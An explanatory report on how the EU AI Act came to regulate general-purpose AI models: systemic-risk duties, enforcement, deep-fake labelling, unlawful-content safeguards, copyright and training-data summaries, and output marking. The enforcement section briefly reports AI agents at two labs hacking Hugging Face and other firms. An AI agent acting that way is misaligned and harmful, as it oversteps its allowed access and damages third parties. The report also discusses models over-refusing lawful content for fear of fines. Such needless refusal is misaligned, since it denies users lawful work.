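On 7 November 2023 the Spanish presidency proposed that the Commission alone should enforce certain duties for foundation models, and that it should have the power to demand access to a model. The most powerful models would also undergo adversarial testing, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

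France, Germany and Italy opposed this approach. In a joint paper of 18 November they asked for a code of conduct instead of statutory duties for foundation models, with sanctions only after repeated breaches. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they argued the risks lie in how people apply AI systems, not in the technology itself. Two young model developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, were based in France and Germany respectively.

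Three days before the paper, Parliament's co-rapporteur Brando Benifei said the deadlock could be resolved by leaving foundation models out of the text and dealing with them through implementing acts, though he added that "delegating is not the desired scenario". Using implementing acts would have been close to the Council's original position.

In the Council of the EU's note of 28 November, the presidency proposed a compromise that put duties in the law but described them as "very limited". All providers of general-purpose AI models would have to evaluate and document their models. Those whose models posed a "systemic risk" would also have to assess and mitigate that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. They could show compliance by following a code of practice, which gave the three governments part of what they wanted.

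The note presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities, one ground for the systemic-risk label, if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). A second ground was reach, which the note presumed once a model had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The final Act lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 and made the number of business users one of several criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model. The tenfold difference mattered at the time because outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, above the final threshold but well below the note's.

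The final Act also dropped the implementing acts that would have adapted the high-risk requirements to general purpose systems, which the November note had still included. The Commission can change the computing threshold, but only through a delegated act, which Parliament can veto, rather than the implementing act the note had proposed.

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to decide in advance which risks they consider acceptable and to test for four dangers in particular: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and this goes further than Article 28b did. Signing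 is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply to every provider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its availability in the EU and fine its provider.

Its first major case concerns AI agents that hacked other companies' systems. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were testing the new powers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers doubt the Act applies, because it exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The Council text contained a similar exemption for research and development, and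 Parliament's Article 28b applied only to models that a provider put on the market or into service.

As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms, and formal investigations could open that month.

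## Generative AI: disclosure, unlawful content and copyright

The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the Council of the EU's text mentioned "generative AI systems", meaning systems that produce content. Under Article 4a, the transparency duties of Article 52 also applied to general purpose AI systems, with no need for an implementing act. A chatbot's provider would therefore have had to make clear to people that they were dealing with a machine.

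The Council's text had no separate duties for generative models and no rule on copyright. Its Article 10 standards for training data covered relevance, errors and bias, but not whether the developer was allowed to copy the data. Article 4b mentioned intellectual property only to protect the AI provider's own rights and trade secrets.

### Whom Parliament's extra duties would have bound

Article 28b(4) of the European Parliament's text applied to developers whose foundation models power generative AI systems, and to companies that specialise a foundation model into such a system. Both had to:

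- (a) comply with the transparency duty in Article 52(1);
- (b) train the model, and where applicable design and develop it, with "adequate safeguards" against generating content in breach of Union law;
- (c) document and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of training data protected by copyright.

These duties were easier for the original developer to meet than for a company that specialises its model. The company can add filters and describe the data it used for fine-tuning, but it usually cannot retrain the original model and may not know what data that model was trained on. Article 28b(4) did not limit the company's duties to its own contribution, so on a literal reading the company would have had to summarise data it had never seen.

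### Chatbots and deep fakes

Both versions of Article 52(1) required providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Parliament also wanted people to be told more where "appropriate and relevant", including whether a human oversees the system, who is responsible for its decisions and how to challenge them. This would help a customer whose request a bank's chatbot has refused, but would hardly matter to someone using a chatbot to write poems.

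Clause (a) covered less than Parliament's own recital suggested. According to recital 60g, generative models should ensure transparency about content being produced by AI, not a human. But clause (a) relied on Article 52(1), which concerns people who interact with an AI system. Somebody who reads a machine-written review on a shopping site does not interact with one, so clause (a) would not have entitled that reader to a notice. Neither text required developers to build a mark into their models' output.

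Both texts placed the duty to disclose deep fakes on whoever used the system, not on its developer. They differed on nearly everything else about that duty, and Article 50(4) of the final Act combines elements of both.

| | Council text | Parliament text | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | Images, audio and video | Text, audio and visual content | Images, audio and video, with a separate rule for some published text |
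| Subject | Existing people, objects, places, entities or events | People who appear to say or do things they did not, without their consent | Existing people, objects, places, entities or events |
| Private individuals | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Label | A disclosure that the content is artificial | A clearly visible label and, whenever possible, the name of whoever made the content | A disclosure that the content is artificial |
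| Art and satire | Exempt if evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional | A lighter disclosure that does not hamper the display of the work | A lighter disclosure that does not hamper the display of the work |

Two incidents from spring 2023 show how the definitions differ. In May a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media. The Council text would have required a label because the picture appeared to show a real place. Parliament's would not, because the picture did not show anyone saying or doing anything. A month earlier the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* had printed an "interview" with the racing driver Michael Schumacher in which AI had written his answers. Parliament's definition covered this kind of fake, but the Council's did not include text.

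The Council text imposed stricter rules on private individuals than Parliament's. Its Article 2(8) exempted people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of users, except those under Article 52. A teenager who posted a fake video of a teacher would therefore have had to label it. Parliament kept "users" in its rule on deep fakes, but elsewhere it replaced the term with "deployers", and its recital 59 excluded personal use.

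The Council's full exemption for satire was simpler, but viewers who came across a clip outside its original programme would have had no warning that it was fake. Parliament required a discreet notice even for evident satire. It also lifted the labelling duty entirely where this was "necessary" for freedom of expression or of the arts, but did not explain when a satirist would need to conceal that a video was fake.

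Parliament's rule on AI-generated text covered only text about a person. The final Act drops that condition but covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Publishers are exempt if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

### Safeguards against unlawful content

Clause (b) had no counterpart in the Council text. It referred only to "Union law", which leaves out much of what people usually call illegal speech, because defamation and insult are mostly matters of national law. EU law does cover child sexual abuse material, terrorist propaganda, incitement to racist hatred, copyright infringement and the misuse of personal data. The limit may have been deliberate, since clause (c) mentions both Union and national legislation. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, defines illegal content in terms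 of both.

Whether content is legal often depends on context that a model doesn't have. A terrorist group's slogan may be lawful in a history lesson but unlawful in a recruitment leaflet, and a parody may lawfully borrow from a song when a plain copy would infringe copyright. A developer that feared a fine could have made its model refuse to generate anything that might be unlawful, and users would have lost some lawful content.

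Parliament anticipated this by requiring safeguards "without prejudice to fundamental rights, including the freedom of expression". The EU's Court of Justice had applied that freedom to upload filters in April 2022, when it ruled on a Polish challenge and held that a filter that cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with it. Upload filters are an imperfect comparison, because they block something a person has already made, while a user whose request a model refuses can still write the text without help. Still, a developer could have cited the ruling to defend a filter that blocks sparingly against demands for a stricter one.

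Hacker, Engel and Mauer, the legal scholars who had criticised the Council's approach to risk, proposed borrowing from the Digital Services Act instead. Users and specialised "trusted flaggers" would report unlawful outputs, and developers would have to respond. This would direct attention to real cases, but it works only after a model has produced the content and is of little use for open models that people run on their own computers.

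The final Act contains no general version of clause (b). Recital 110 mentions illegal content among the possible systemic risks of the most capable models, which leaves out smaller ones. The Act gained a narrower version of the clause in 2026. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), since 2 December the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

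The draft of this ban in the Council of the EU's note of 30 April 2026 closely resembles clause (b). A provider whose system was not meant to generate such images would still break the law if the system could foreseeably and reproducibly do so and lacked "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The note lists data cleaning, refusal training and output filters as examples, and describes the duty as one "of means rather than ends". By naming two kinds of content, the legislators avoided most of the uncertainty in Parliament's clause, which covered any breach of EU law.

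### The copyright rules behind clause (c)

Training a model involves copying the training data, and copying a protected work normally requires permission. Article 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790, the EU's 2019 copyright directive, makes an exception for text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Anyone may copy works for this purpose, including for profit, under two conditions:

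1. They must have lawful access to the work, for instance because it is freely available online or they have a subscription.
2. The rightholder must not have expressly reserved the right to mine it. For works published online, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an example of an appropriate way to do so.

A newspaper can opt out of text and data mining by listing AI companies' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) in its site's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may copy. A developer then needs a licence to mine its articles. If the newspaper does nothing, the developer may copy them for mining without asking or paying. Research organisations have a separate exception in Article 3 of the Copyright Directive, which rightholders cannot opt out of.

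Recital 60h stated that the Act was without prejudice to EU copyright law, and Article 28b did not require developers to buy licences. The summary required by clause (c) would only have helped rightholders find out whether somebody had used their work.

### Could a developer have written the summary?

Suppose a developer trains a language model on several billion scraped web pages. Copyright arises without registration when an author creates an original work, and the threshold for originality is low, so news articles, holiday photographs and many forum posts can be protected. Some of the pages are free to use because their author died more than 70 years ago or the text is a statute. No register lists these pages, and many pages do not name their author.

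The developer could not have sorted the protected pages from the rest at this scale, so to comply with clause (c) it would have had to treat nearly everything as protected and describe the whole collection. That is feasible, but the reference to copyright would then add almost nothing. The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais made a similar objection in May 2023, pointing to the low threshold for protection, the lack of registration and the poor state of ownership data. He thought legislators should concentrate on making the opt-out work.

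Rightholders wanted more detail. In April 2023, 42 German associations and trade unions representing over 140,000 authors and performers called for stricter rules on generative AI because of the threat to their copyright. The argument for listing individual works is that rightholders cannot otherwise enforce the opt-out. A photographer who has reserved her rights cannot tell from outside whether a developer respected the reservation, and she cannot negotiate a licence or sue without some evidence of copying. Her picture may also have reached the training data through another website with no reservation.

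Developers replied that such lists were unworkable and would reveal trade secrets. OpenAI had already declined to describe GPT-4's training data in March 2023, citing competition and safety. Listing works and their owners would be hard, but listing websites would be much easier because a crawler can record the address of each page it copies. The risk to trade secrets also depends on the level of detail. A competitor would learn more from the proportions of the data and the methods used to clean it than from knowing that a developer scraped a well-known newspaper.

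The scholar Martin Senftleben proposed that providers of generative AI pay a levy, which collecting societies would distribute to authors. Authors would then not have to prove that a model had used a particular work. But somebody would still have to decide how to divide the money, and authors who object to any use of their work would gain little.

### From Parliament's clause to the Commission's template

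The Council of the EU's compromise of 28 November 2023 kept the phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" but applied it to all "content used for training" instead of only protected training data, so developers would no longer have to work out what was protected. The summary would follow a template from the AI Office. The compromise also added a duty to have a policy for respecting copyright, including the opt-outs.

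The final Act adopted both duties in Article 53(1)(c) and (d), and they apply to all general-purpose AI models, not only generative ones. The copyright policy goes beyond Parliament's text, because a developer that ignores opt-outs risks a fine under the AI Act as well as a lawsuit. According to recital 106, the policy must meet EU standards wherever the training took place. This matters for models trained in the United States, because copyright law normally depends on where the copying happens. But a court may not give this rule full effect, since it appears only in a recital.

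The Act's final position on the training data summary was closer to that of the developers. Recital 107 calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, for example one that lists the main data collections. Under recital 108, the AI Office checks whether a provider has fulfilled its duties without assessing each work in the training data.

The Commission published the template for training data summaries on 24 July 2025. Providers must describe the types and approximate size of their training data and name the large public datasets they used. They must also say whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data, and how they respected opt-outs. For scraped data, they must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

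If a large company scraped a million domains, its summary would name 100,000 of them. The list would probably include a national newspaper but not a photographer's small website, and it would not show which of the newspaper's articles the company had copied. Providers have to disclose whether they have licensing agreements with rightholders, but not with whom. The template therefore helps large publishers decide whether to investigate further, but helps individual authors much less. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

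Under the copyright chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, signatories agree to follow robots.txt, not to circumvent paywalls, to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to accept complaints from rightholders.

### What the courts have made of the exception

On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled against the photographer Robert Kneschke, who had sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets for AI training. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs in 2021 from a picture agency whose terms of use prohibited automated copying. The court held that the text and data mining exceptions covered the download, and that an opt-out written in ordinary prose was not machine-readable by the technical standards of 2021. Language models can now read terms of use, so a court might decide differently about a more recent download. Rightholders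 are still safer using a format that crawlers already recognise.

The other ruling favoured rightholders. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court decided a case that GEMA, a German collecting society for music, had brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, that this amounted to copying, and that the exception did not cover it, because memorising a text goes beyond analysing it. It was a first-instance ruling, and OpenAI disagreed with it.

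If other courts follow the Munich court, a developer whose model memorises a work would need a licence even if the author never opted out. Authors could then sometimes prove their case by prompting the model, without relying on the summary. In a case between the publisher Like Company and Google, a Hungarian court referred related questions to the EU's Court of Justice in April 2025.

### Marking AI content and the 2026 delay

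The duty to mark AI output first appeared in the compromise of November 2023. Neither the Council's 2022 position nor the Parliament's 2023 position included it. The compromise required providers of general-purpose AI models to make synthetic audio, images, video and text detectable through a machine-readable mark. Article 50(2) of the final Act moved this duty to providers of AI systems, including general-purpose ones, and exempted tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input.

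A machine-readable mark can be a watermark hidden in the pixels of an image or a signed note in the file's metadata. Platforms and fact-checkers can detect marked AI content even if the person who posts it doesn't disclose it, which fills part of the gap in clause (a). But a screenshot removes metadata, and paraphrasing can destroy a watermark in text. The Act requires marks to be effective and robust only "as far as this is technically feasible".

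Article 50 started to apply on 2 August 2026, but by then lawmakers had given existing systems four more months to add the marks. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July that amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. In April the negotiators had still been discussing a transition of six months, as the Council's note of that month shows.

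According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, generative systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, while newer ones had to comply immediately. The duties on chatbots and deep fakes were not delayed. The Commission has issued guidelines on Article 50 to help companies comply, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Providers that fail to mark their output face the same maximum fine as those that breach the rules for general-purpose AI models.
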